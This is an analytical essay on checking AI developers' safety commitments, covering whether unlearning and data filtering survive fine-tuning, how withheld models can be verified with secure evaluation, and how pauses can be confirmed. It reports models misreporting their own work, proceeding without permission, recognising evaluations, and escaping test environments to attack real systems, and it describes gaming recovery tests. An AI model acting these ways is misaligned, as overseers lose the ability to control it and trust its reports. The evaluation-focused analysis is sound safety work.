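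Fine-tuning is the most informative test, but a model that answers virology questions after being fine-tuned on virology may simply have learned the subject again. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by choosing facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated twentieth-century events. They had Llama 3 8B unlearn all the facts, fine-tuned it on four-fifths of them (628 questions), and tested it on the remaining 157. Success on those 157 could only come from knowledge still in the weights. As a check, they gave similar training to a model using invented birthdays it had never seen, and it scored at most 31 per cent on the birthdays they had held back, not far above guessing.

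They tested RMU and two other methods on historical dates, general knowledge and a version of WMDP with the overlapping questions removed. In every case fine-tuning brought accuracy back to at least 88 per cent of the original model's, so most of the information had been hidden rather than removed. Stronger unlearning did not help much. Even when they applied RMU so heavily that the model lost most of its other knowledge, fine-tuning still recovered the historical dates.

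Their 88 per cent is a plain ratio of two scores, which gives some credit for guessing. A model that knew nothing would score 25 per cent on a four-option test, and if the original had scored 70, the ratio would be 36 per cent. A better measure for judging a commitment is the share of the lost score that returns:

recovery = (score after fine-tuning − unlearned score) / (original score − unlearned score)

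Suppose a model scored 70 per cent originally, 28 per cent after unlearning and 62 per cent after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning recovered 34 of the 42 points lost, or 81 per cent. The developer could truthfully announce a fall of 42 points, but only 8 of them would remain after fine-tuning. None of these researchers compares unlearning with carbon credits, but a carbon assessor would call the 42-point claim over-crediting by a factor of about five.

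### Eight methods against eleven tests

Che, Casper and colleagues ran the broadest comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, saved eight versions from each, added one public model, and tested all 65 against five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. Their fine-tuning tests were small, with at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. The table gives WMDP biology scores for the best version from each of five methods, with recovery calculated from those scores. The last column gives scores on a test of long written answers, on which the original model scored 7.8 out of 10.

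| Method | Score after unlearning (originally 70%) | Score after the strongest tampering test | Recovery | Long answers, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26% | 57% | 70% | 6.8 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 65% | 88% | 7.1 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 66% | 91% | 7.6 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 67% | 93% | 1.3 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 36% | 19% | 1.2 |

The other three methods recovered between 84 and 102 per cent. Representation rerouting had looked best before tampering because it combined a very low WMDP score with almost no loss elsewhere. Only tamper attack resistance withstood tampering, but it hardly counts as a success because the resulting model often struggled to write fluently. A single training step raised the WMDP score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

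Tampering tests are also useful for a model whose weights never leave the developer. On 64 of the 65 models, fine-tuning recovered at least as much of the removed capability as the best prompt attack did. This was still true for 60 of the models when the UK AI Security Institute tried its own private attacks. Fine-tuning therefore gives a fairly cautious estimate of what a future jailbreak might extract, and an evaluator should ask for permission to fine-tune the model even if customers will never do so.

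A developer can make unlearning look durable by choosing an easy test. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) reports that a new method stayed stable after fine-tuning on 15 samples in one test and 5 in another, with its quality score falling only from 7.01 to about 6.6. Fine-tuning on so few samples reveals little about how the method would hold up against a determined attacker. Testing on planted facts can also make a method look better than it is. When Deeb and Roger first taught a model the invented birthdays and then had it unlearn them, two of the three methods kept recovery, on their ratio, below 35 per cent. Knowledge from pretraining, which would make up most of a dangerous capability, came back far more easily.

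Reversal can also happen by accident. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can undo unlearning. A company that trains a downloaded model on its customer emails might therefore restore the unlearned knowledge. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports the conclusion that existing methods are about as robust as ordinary safety training and mostly hide knowledge instead of removing it.

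All these tests work better for facts than for skills. Deeb and Roger's design requires facts that can't be inferred from one another, and they acknowledge that such a test would be hard to build for a skill like coding, where practice on one problem helps with the next. The best available test therefore doesn't cover a developer's promise to remove a model's ability to plan a cyberattack.

### Why the knowledge comes back

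An experiment by Lee and colleagues explains much of this. They trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second model on the English text alone. The English-only model was the ideal result of unlearning Korean, because it had never learned any. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable.

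When the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model picked it up much faster than the English-only model. Its answers had matched those of a model that knew no Korean, but its weights still held knowledge of the language. A model trained from random weights to copy the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. So even a perfect match in behaviour doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, and the history of a model's weights can greatly affect how fast it learns.

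This suggests a remedy. A developer can unlearn a subject with any ordinary method, and then distil the result into a new model with random weights. The new model learns what the unlearned model does, but does not inherit what it hides. Because this means training a model from scratch, Lee and colleagues also tried a cheaper version, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

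damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

Here β sets the strength of the noise and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model to replace. A higher α makes the unlearning more robust but increases the computing needed for the repair. At its strongest, the method was as hard to undo as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80 per cent of the computing. It needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

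The results were weaker on Gemma 2 2B, a more realistic, open-weight model from Google. With the WMDP questions, the method slowed relearning but lowered the general knowledge score by nearly 5 per cent, and some rival methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled on too little data, only 0.015 per cent as much as the original training set. Large developers could use much more, and many already distil their models to make them cheaper to run.

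Distillation also lets an evaluator inspect how the new model was made. The evaluator can confirm that it started from random weights, and can check which model it copied and what data was used. Thudi and colleagues recommend this kind of evidence about process, and the evaluator can follow it with a fine-tuning test.

### Keeping the knowledge out from the start

A developer can avoid the problem of hidden knowledge by filtering the subject out of the training data before pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). One was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, a program flagged documents containing at least two blocklisted terms, such as the names of pathogens. The strictest filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8 per cent of the pretraining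 documents. A gentler version ran some of them through a classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but scored no better than chance on WMDP questions they had to answer without seeing the options. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific papers, over 10,000 steps, and found them more than ten times as resistant as models unlearned with the best post-training methods. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles restored none of the filtered knowledge, though it quickly undid the post-training methods.

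Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, challenged that result using the same models. A model's weights can be rewritten in many ways that leave its answers unchanged but alter how it responds to fine-tuning. After Rosati and colleagues rewrote the filtered model's weights in one of these ways, its accuracy on the fine-tuning questions matched the unfiltered model's, at about 69 per cent, within 293 training steps. They describe the resistance that O'Brien's group found as an artefact of how the weights were written.

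That goes further than their evidence. On questions they had kept out of the fine-tuning, which are a better measure of knowledge, the rewritten filtered model scored 54 per cent and the unfiltered one 60 per cent. They also ran only three trials of each model, and these were far shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original experiment. Filtering probably makes a model harder to retrain, but by less than the original comparison suggested.

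Rosati and colleagues also did the reverse, which is more worrying for a verifier. After they rewrote the unfiltered model, it learned more slowly than the filtered one and ended with only 43 per cent on the held-back questions, although it had lost no knowledge. A developer that knows the settings of a recovery test could do this to pass it. Deeb and Roger had earlier broken a similar defence by searching more widely for settings that worked. An evaluator should therefore choose the fine-tuning method independently, try many variants and report the most successful.

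Rosati and colleagues also proved, more generally, that a model can contain no information about a subject, in the strict statistical sense, and still learn it in a single step. Removing knowledge therefore doesn't guarantee that it will be slow to relearn, just as a brilliant student who has never opened a chemistry book could still learn the subject by the end of term. A commitment should specify whether the developer promises to remove the knowledge or to make it slow to relearn.

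Results on larger or more specialised models are mixed. Models that predict protein sequences, for example, could help someone design a pathogen. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on data from which they had removed viral proteins. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in the larger models than in the smaller ones, and left performance on other proteins almost unaffected. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance, for less than $80 even for the largest model.

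In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained a model on filtered data and, during pretraining, also regularly trained it to get worse at medical text. To match the performance of an unfiltered model at 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical text as after filtering alone. The result is promising, but the model is tiny by current standards, and nobody has shown that the advantage survives the kind of rewriting that Rosati and colleagues used. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists resistance to harmful fine-tuning as an unsolved problem.

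### Permanence as a price

As with deletion, the measure of permanence is the cost of a reversal, here compared with the cost of training an equally capable model from scratch:

relative permanence = cost of recovery / cost of training afresh

A value of 1 means that the unlearned model gives an attacker no head start, while a value near zero means that the attacker gets almost the whole capability without effort. The experiments allow rough estimates of this value.

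| Experiment | What recovery took | Share of the original training |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning in Llama 3 8B (Che and colleagues) | At most 128 examples | Below 0.00001% |
| Filtering in a 6.9-billion-parameter language model (O'Brien and colleagues) | Up to 305 million tokens | About 0.06% |
| Filtering in a 3-billion-parameter protein model (Maiwald and colleagues) | 14 to 24 billion billion operations | About 0.2% to 0.4% |

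The figure for Llama 3 assumes examples of up to 2,000 tokens each and the roughly 15 trillion tokens that Meta reported using for pretraining. The figure for the protein model uses the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter per token. Even if both figures are somewhat wrong, filtering withstands thousands of times more training than unlearning does, but an attacker can still overcome it with less than half a per cent of the compute the developer used.

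Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full attempt to undo the filtering by O'Brien's group costs about $50. At similar prices, training the model would have cost around $75,000. If the method from *DETER* made recovery 20 times as expensive for this model too, an attempt would cost about $1,000. That would stop a bored teenager but not a terrorist group with funding. The cost of training afresh also falls every year, so even a relative permanence of 1 doesn't give indefinite protection.

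These prices don't include the data, which may be the larger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that producing the WMDP questions and texts cost more than $200,000, and that truly dangerous material would be harder to obtain. They expect attackers to be limited more by access to good data than by computing. This obstacle doesn't exist for viral proteins, because most of the sequences are public. An assessor therefore needs a separate estimate for each subject, and should check whether a suitable collection of texts is already available to download.

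Counting training steps is less useful because, as O'Brien and colleagues observe, someone who can fine-tune a model for 100 steps can almost certainly do it for several thousand. A developer could instead promise that recovery will stay below 20 per cent after an independent evaluator has spent $10,000 on computing and used every relevant public dataset. (The numbers are illustrative, and testing for a more dangerous skill would require a larger budget.) The evaluator should run the same tests on the original model, and on a model that never learned the subject if one exists. Without the second comparison, it is hard to tell whether fine-tuning is restoring knowledge the unlearned model retained or teaching it the subject anew.

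A developer that keeps the original weights can recover the capability at any time by going back to them. Some newer training methods confine knowledge of a dangerous subject to a small set of parameters that the developer can remove before release. As Maiwald and colleagues note, this produces one model for the public and another for trusted users. This arrangement may be sensible, but the developer still has the capability.

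### Did the model have the skill to begin with?

A developer can't remove a capability that the model never had. If a weak model scores 30 per cent on a four-option test and 25 per cent after unlearning, it has lost almost nothing, even though it now performs no better than chance. The original score is the baseline, and it can be too high, just as a forest project's forecast of deforestation can be. For example, O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the public WMDP biology test, so a model can appear to have considerable knowledge of virology when it has only learned a pattern in how the questions are written.

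Their own unfiltered model reached only 50 per cent on the public test, because they stopped training it at about that point to save money for other experiments. They knew about the flaw and also used a stricter version of the test, which left out the 400 or so questions that other models could answer from the options alone. But the gap between 46 and 50 shows that a headline score can mean very little. An evaluator should measure the baseline on questions that cannot be answered by such tricks, and should do so before the developer has any reason to want a high score.

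Filtering makes the baseline harder to measure, since there is no earlier version of the model that knew the subject. O'Brien and colleagues solved this by training a twin model on unfiltered data, but a developer is unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a second model just to measure what the first one is missing. It could train small twins instead, but results from protein models suggest that these would understate the effect, because filtering made a bigger difference in larger models. Unlike most errors in carbon markets, this one would put the developer at a disadvantage.

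The filtering may not be additional. Maiwald and colleagues describe it as widespread in commercial models, and several leading developers have mentioned doing it. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none of those developers had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how well the filter worked. If a company already filters its data for weapons-related material, a promise to continue adds little this year. An assessor could ask for the filter used on the previous model and count only the additional documents that the new filter removes.

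A model can also answer questions about a subject it doesn't know if it is given the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions with the help of an AI model, and asked each one with and without a scientific abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did badly without the abstract but well with it, because they could still use facts supplied in the text. Anyone who attaches the right paper or connects the model to a search engine can therefore recover much of the lost performance without changing the model's weights.

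This is weaker evidence against additionality than it first appears. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search engine can find the dangerous document, a person could find it too, so the model may add little. That is true of single facts, but a capable model might still help by combining twenty papers that a novice would struggle to understand, and an open-book test with one abstract per question doesn't measure that. An evaluator should compare three groups of people doing a harmless stand-in task: one with only a search engine, one with a search engine and the unlearned model, and one with a search engine and the original model. Unlearning has achieved something only if the second group does clearly worse than the third.

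Combining defences helps somewhat. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on a chosen subject, stopped the model from using an attached abstract and worked well alongside filtering. But no combination held up when fine-tuning was combined with an attached abstract. If the developer keeps the weights private, outsiders can't freely fine-tune the model, and its ability to read attached documents may even be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give only trusted researchers access to a database of the filtered-out material. The security of this arrangement would depend on who can open the database.

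## Checking that a finished model is being held back from release

A developer that unlearns a dangerous skill but keeps the original weights is withholding the original model. The model still works, and the commitment covers only who may use it and for what. This commitment should be easier to check than deletion or unlearning, because an evaluator can run the model. But "withheld" can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

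| What the developer promises | What would confirm it | What outsiders can see for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| No public release | A check that no product runs the model, under any name | Whether a model of that name is on sale |
| Release to chosen users only | The list of users, their contracts and their usage logs | What those users choose to tell them |
| Safeguards that block some uses | Repeated attempts to get round the safeguards | A good deal, since anyone with an account can try |
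| No use even inside the company | Records of every chip that could have run the model | Almost nothing |

People can easily mistake the first promise for the last. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed Model 2, a model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, its best model at the time. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, but its staff were using it "heavily" for coding, generating data and long autonomous tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one. So although the public did go without Model 2, withholding it was not additional, and Anthropic didn't present it as a sacrifice.

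### What outsiders could confirm in four cases

The best-known early case is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it first published a version with less than a tenth of the full model's 1.5 billion parameters. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November. Outsiders could test each published version and reasonably guess what the next could do. Some researchers thought the warnings were mostly publicity. In August, two graduate students published their own model of the same size, trained using about $50,000 of cloud computing, so withholding the full model for the last two months or so protected very little. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but that would be expected whether the precaution had worked or had never been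 necessary.

Anthropic has offered its Mythos models only to chosen users. The first, Mythos Preview, went to selected organisations in spring 2026 because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Outsiders who can use a model can also report on what it does, and *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) compiles the public evidence. Anthropic's reasons are harder to confirm than the model's skill. A large model is expensive to serve, and rivals find it harder to distil a model that has few users, so Anthropic might have kept the list short for business reasons alone. An assessor could compare the number of applicants Anthropic turned away with the number of chips it had free.

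Anthropic has also restricted what customers may do, adding safeguards related to the development of frontier AI models when it introduced Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It worried about speeding up other developers whose safeguards might be weaker than its own, according to the system card (a developer's published report on a model's tests) quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Anthropic's own staff used Mythos 5 heavily, but the safeguards make it harder for competitors to catch up by using Anthropic's best models, even if the worry is sincere.

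OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is the clearest case of a company dropping a product it had meant to sell. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to proceed without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

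News outlets disagreed about what OpenAI had decided. Beaumont (2026), *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, from the Associated Press, called it a delay, while Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model. An assessor would want to know which it was, because a delayed model would still be released later. Outsiders could see that no GPT-6.1 Astra appeared in October, but they had to rely on OpenAI and on reporters who had spoken to it for the planned launch date, the new skills and the failed tests.

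The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. Customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new model than they would have with an October launch. If GPT-6.2 Astra is the cancelled model with more post-training, OpenAI delayed the model rather than cancelling it. If OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra separately and would have launched it in November anyway, customers missed only a few weeks of access to GPT-6.1.

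OpenAI reported in the system card that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as the older GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). This closely resembles one of the two faults for which OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra. The fault may be much milder in the new model, but nobody outside OpenAI can compare the two models.

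OpenAI also had good commercial reasons to cancel, and might have done so even if it had cared only about its customers. An assistant that misreports its own work is a poor product, and there is less reason to release one when the company expects to have a better one soon. The news also came a day before OpenAI's developer conference and a White House meeting of AI executives, when looking careful was especially useful.

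Outsiders know least about Anthropic's hold of November 2026, a pause in general releases until its misuse classifiers improve. CNN reported the pause in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), based on an essay by Amodei. The passage Johnson quotes from the essay gives no model names, original launch dates or classifier scores, so an outsider can't tell when the hold began or what would end it. Because the pause covers only general releases, Anthropic could also still sell the same models to chosen customers.

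Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission. It may have given up fairly little in this hold. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any public model on 3 December, so the company could hold back its next models without losing first place. It could also use the chips that weren't serving a new model to serve existing customers or do research. Launch plans from before the decision, and forecasts of sales and chip use, would help an assessor judge how much Anthropic gave up.

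### Testing the model that the developer says it is holding

An evaluator should first confirm that the model has the capability. A company can gain a reputation for both power and restraint by hinting that it has a model too dangerous to release, and nobody can contradict it. In late November, for example, rumours spread that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption with AI. Nolan reported that Anthropic had not confirmed the rumours and that some experts thought they were overblown.

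The relevant result is a difference between two scores:

withheld capability = held model's score − score of the best model the public can use

If the held model scores 80 per cent on a hacking test and a public model scores 75, the developer is withholding only the five-point difference. The test also has to be hard enough to separate the two models. The UK's AI Security Institute built its most difficult cyber range yet, a simulated network for a model to break into, and OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra both beat it (Kovacs, 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*). This is good outside evidence that the two models can hack, but the range can no longer be used to measure how much better a stronger model is. Similarly, Anthropic was less confident in its risk assessment for Model 2 than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

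The evaluator then has to confirm that the tested model is the one the developer is holding back. An evaluator with access to the model files can do this by comparing hashes. But developers are reluctant to give outsiders access to their weights, and evaluators don't want to hand over test questions that the developer could train on.

Secure evaluation is meant to protect both sides. MIRI's *Summary*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, describes the idea for agreements between countries. Both sides approve the code, which then runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Nvidia already sells AI chips with a version of this. A test of a withheld model might go as follows:

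1. The developer and the evaluator read and approve the test program.
2. The developer loads its encrypted weights and the evaluator loads encrypted questions. Only the protected hardware can decrypt them.
3. The hardware computes a hash of the weights and a hash of the program, then runs the test.
4. It releases the scores and both hashes, signed with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
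5. The evaluator checks the signature and compares the hash of the weights with the one that the developer registered for the withheld model.

MIRI is mainly concerned about a developer that sneaks in a weaker model to look safe. A developer that wants credit for restraint is instead tempted to make its model look as dangerous as possible. It could attach better hacking tools or write prompts that coach the model through the test, and the hash of the weights would still match. The approved program should therefore specify the tools and prompts as well. Evaluators should also give the best public model the same help, or the difference between the two models' scores will be too large. Inflated forest baselines create the same problem, though MIRI doesn't draw that comparison.

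The hardware is another weak point. MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the private key from a current chip and use it to fake the chip's location. The same key could sign a fake test report. Basic versions of secure evaluation will probably be available soon, but existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a determined government. Most companies are less of a concern because they are less willing than a hostile state to break the law. An evaluator who watches the developer's staff copy the file, compute its hash and run the test may get most of the benefit of secure evaluation without special hardware.

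A developer could also register one version of a model as withheld and use a near-identical copy every day. Comparing hashes would not reveal this, because changing a single weight changes the hash completely. A lightly fine-tuned or compressed copy would therefore look like a different model. An evaluator can look for such copies by giving all the developer's strong models the same questions and comparing their answers in detail, including their mistakes.

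Even when evaluators test the right model on hardware that hasn't been tampered with, the score can be wrong because the model recognises the test. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had. A model that behaves differently under test might fail to show a skill it has, and protected hardware doesn't prevent this. Fine-tuning the model on similar tasks, as evaluators do with unlearned models, is a better safeguard.

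### Checking use, substitutes and theft

Once the evaluator knows what the model can do, they should find out who has been using it. If only chosen users may access the model, the access logs should match the agreed list, and the evaluator should ask whether those users can pass the model on to contractors or build products with it. If the developer has promised not to use the model internally, the evaluator also needs records from the chips. For example, if the logs show 40 hours of safety testing but the server that holds the model was busy for 400 hours, someone should be able to explain the other 360.

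Internal use deserves attention even when the developer has promised only to keep the model from the public, because withholding a model does not protect outsiders from accidents during internal testing. Johnson reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal testing environments, and some of them hacked into real systems.

The evaluator should also test the developer's public products for the withheld skill, because customers may get the skill even if the model itself is never released. Anthropic's staff used Model 2 to generate data. If they train a later public model on such data, that model may pick up some of Model 2's abilities, and Anthropic could still truthfully say it had never released Model 2. It would be sensible to run the capability test on every new product, through the app, the API and any partner that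 resells the model.

When the promise is to block certain uses, testing the public product is the main check. If a safeguard lets through a fraction q of dangerous requests, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If a safeguard stops 99.9 per cent of dangerous requests, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. This assumes that the attempts are independent, and a developer may ban the account long before the thousandth, so the evaluator should test the bans too. Safeguards can also get weaker from one version to the next, so a pass for the previous version is not much evidence about the new one. OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models resisted jailbreaks less well than their predecessors, and had to adjust which requests they refuse.

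Security comes last in this order, but weak security would undermine every earlier measure. Trained refusals are little use after a theft because, according to MIRI, no defence can stop a determined attacker who has the weights from bypassing the refusals. Capping outgoing traffic at 10 megabits a second would lengthen the theft of a compressed model from 40 seconds to more than four and a half days, which gives guards a reasonable chance to notice. The cap would be quite practical for a model that only a few people use, though not for servers that answer millions of customers. Nolan reports that Anthropic has tightened its internal security to make its models harder to steal. An evaluator could ask to see the results of a break-in attempt by hired hackers and a count of the staff who can read the weights.

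Outside users can also distil a model without breaking in. OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation for GPT-6.2. A short customer list reduces the risk, but one dishonest customer may be enough to distil the model.

### How long a withheld skill stays scarce

A developer can pass all of these checks and still lose the benefit overnight, when someone else offers the same skill. In carbon markets displacement and permanence are separate problems. For a withheld model they are nearly the same one, because the result lasts until the skill is available elsewhere. (Neither the companies nor the researchers who measure the gaps between models make this comparison.)

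If a rival sells access to a model with the same capability first, holding a model back becomes less useful, though the rival can still refuse dangerous requests and ban customers. An open-weight model with the capability makes holding back even less useful, because anyone can run it on their own machines and remove its refusals.

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured this second delay by finding, for each open-weight model, the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score on a combined index of tests. The leading open-weight model on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. For cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI, found that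 the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

These lags give a rough expiry date for a hold:

time left = open-weight lag − time since the first comparable closed model came out

If the withheld model would have been the first with its skill, the lag before open-weight models catch up is counted from the day it would have been released. Suppose a developer holds back a model that was due on 1 December 2026. An open-weight model would match its general ability in early March 2027 and its hacking ability in June. If a rival had begun selling a model equally good at hacking four months earlier, only two or three months of the hacking lag would be left on 1 December, and the lag for general ability would already have run out.

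The 93-day figure mixes the time taken to catch up with the wait for the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the other 29 days passed while no better open-weight model appeared. The lags at release are a better guide to how long catching up takes. They were 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Ergo's 175 days matter less because Kimi K3.1 Pro had beaten Ergo's score four weeks earlier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about four months on two other measures, so three months is a reasonable central guess and two to four a reasonable range.

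A hold may last somewhat longer than these figures suggest. As Raschka notes, developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the full lead may be longer than the lag between public releases. Withholding a model may also lengthen the lag. Rivals can learn from a released model by distilling it or studying what it does, but they have much less to copy from a model they can't use.

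### Why an average says little about one skill

The same open-weight models can be three months behind on a general index and six or seven behind on hacking, so lags for a narrower skill could differ even more. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gives an example from within cybersecurity. When Firefox's developers fix a security flaw, the fix becomes public before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim. Epoch AI placed the same model six to seven months behind on hacking overall, so anyone who used that average to judge how long this skill would stay scarce could have been badly wrong.

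Part of the reason is that many skills have a threshold. Mozilla used METR's data on the length of tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human. It estimated a lag of 4.4 months, and the length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so closed models manage tasks longer by a factor of

2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

If the best closed model can do 12-hour tasks, the best open-weight model can do tasks of about seven hours. Withholding the closed model achieves little against an attack that would take an expert six hours, because both models can already do it. A ten-hour attack is beyond the open-weight model, so withholding the closed model still limits access to it, even though the average lag between closed and open-weight models is the same in both cases.

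Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that using one fixed set of benchmarks for all models is a mistake, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. Older tests stop separating the best models, which can make trailing models look closer to the leaders than they are. To check a particular commitment, an evaluator would do better to run the test for the withheld skill on each new open-weight model and declare the hold expired when one passes.

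### Whether a few months are enough for defenders

Defenders of temporary holds reply that nobody expected them to last, and that even a short head start lets people fix what an attacker would exploit. That is a strong argument for some skills. A head start is long enough if

open-weight lag > time to find flaws + time to fix them + time to install the fixes

If defenders took 30 days to find a set of flaws, 30 to fix them and 90 to install the fixes (these figures are invented), they would need 150 days. The cyber lag of six to seven months would be long enough, but the general lag of three months would not. Neither lag is long enough for machines that are updated once a year, as some industrial equipment is. Biology is probably harder still, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than updating a browser.

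*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes an onslaught of critical vulnerability disclosures in autumn 2026, nicknamed "Black October". Security teams were strained, but Lambert's best guess is that more people and money were going into patching behind the scenes, which suggested that the system was working. Lambert also expects the rise in reported flaws to take a long time to level off. Lee's Firefox result complicates the case for finding flaws faster, because each published fix can show an attacker where the flaw was. Faster discovery therefore helps only if updates also reach users quickly.

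The head start also depends on how the model is withheld. If a company locks a model away completely, defenders gain time but can't use the model to find flaws. Giving it to chosen users lets them search their own software for flaws first, at some extra risk of misuse, theft and distillation. By this argument, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos was better than a total hold would have been. The best supporting evidence would be a dated list of serious flaws that those users found and fixed, compared with the date when an open-weight model could first find the same flaws.

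## Checking that a pause in AI development is being kept

A pause in AI development is harder to check than the withholding of a finished model, because there is no finished model that an evaluator can ask to run. The developer says that some of its work has stopped, but its staff still come to the office and its chips are still busy with other jobs.

The effect of a pause depends on which work stops. A developer can stop pretraining new models but keep improving its existing ones with reinforcement learning. It can stop both and still run small experiments to find better training methods. It can also stop the experiments but let its AI agents keep writing research code. According to Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday on the day in September 2026 when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,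 called for an industry slowdown. An agent's workday may be worth much less than a person's, but a pause that exempts agents still allows a lot of research to continue.

### OpenAI's two halts in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed each workload before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on its "latest models intended for deployment" for two weeks. After that, it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather evidence that its models would behave as intended.

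The pause had wide exceptions. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. The phrase "intended for deployment" also seems to exempt models that OpenAI wanted only for research. On 7 August, OpenAI separately paused any work on its upcoming model Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, because it couldn't rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking skills. OpenAI's safety framework already required it to slow down in that case, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The Astra slowdown therefore met an existing commitment, and an assessor shouldn't count it as a new one.

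The dates of the two-week pause are unclear. OpenAI wrote about it in the past tense and didn't say when it began. On the same day, ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that OpenAI "would pause" some training, as though the pause had not yet started. The Associated Press story *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) placed it in July. An assessor who wanted to compare the pause with the electricity use of OpenAI's data centres would not know which two weeks to look at.

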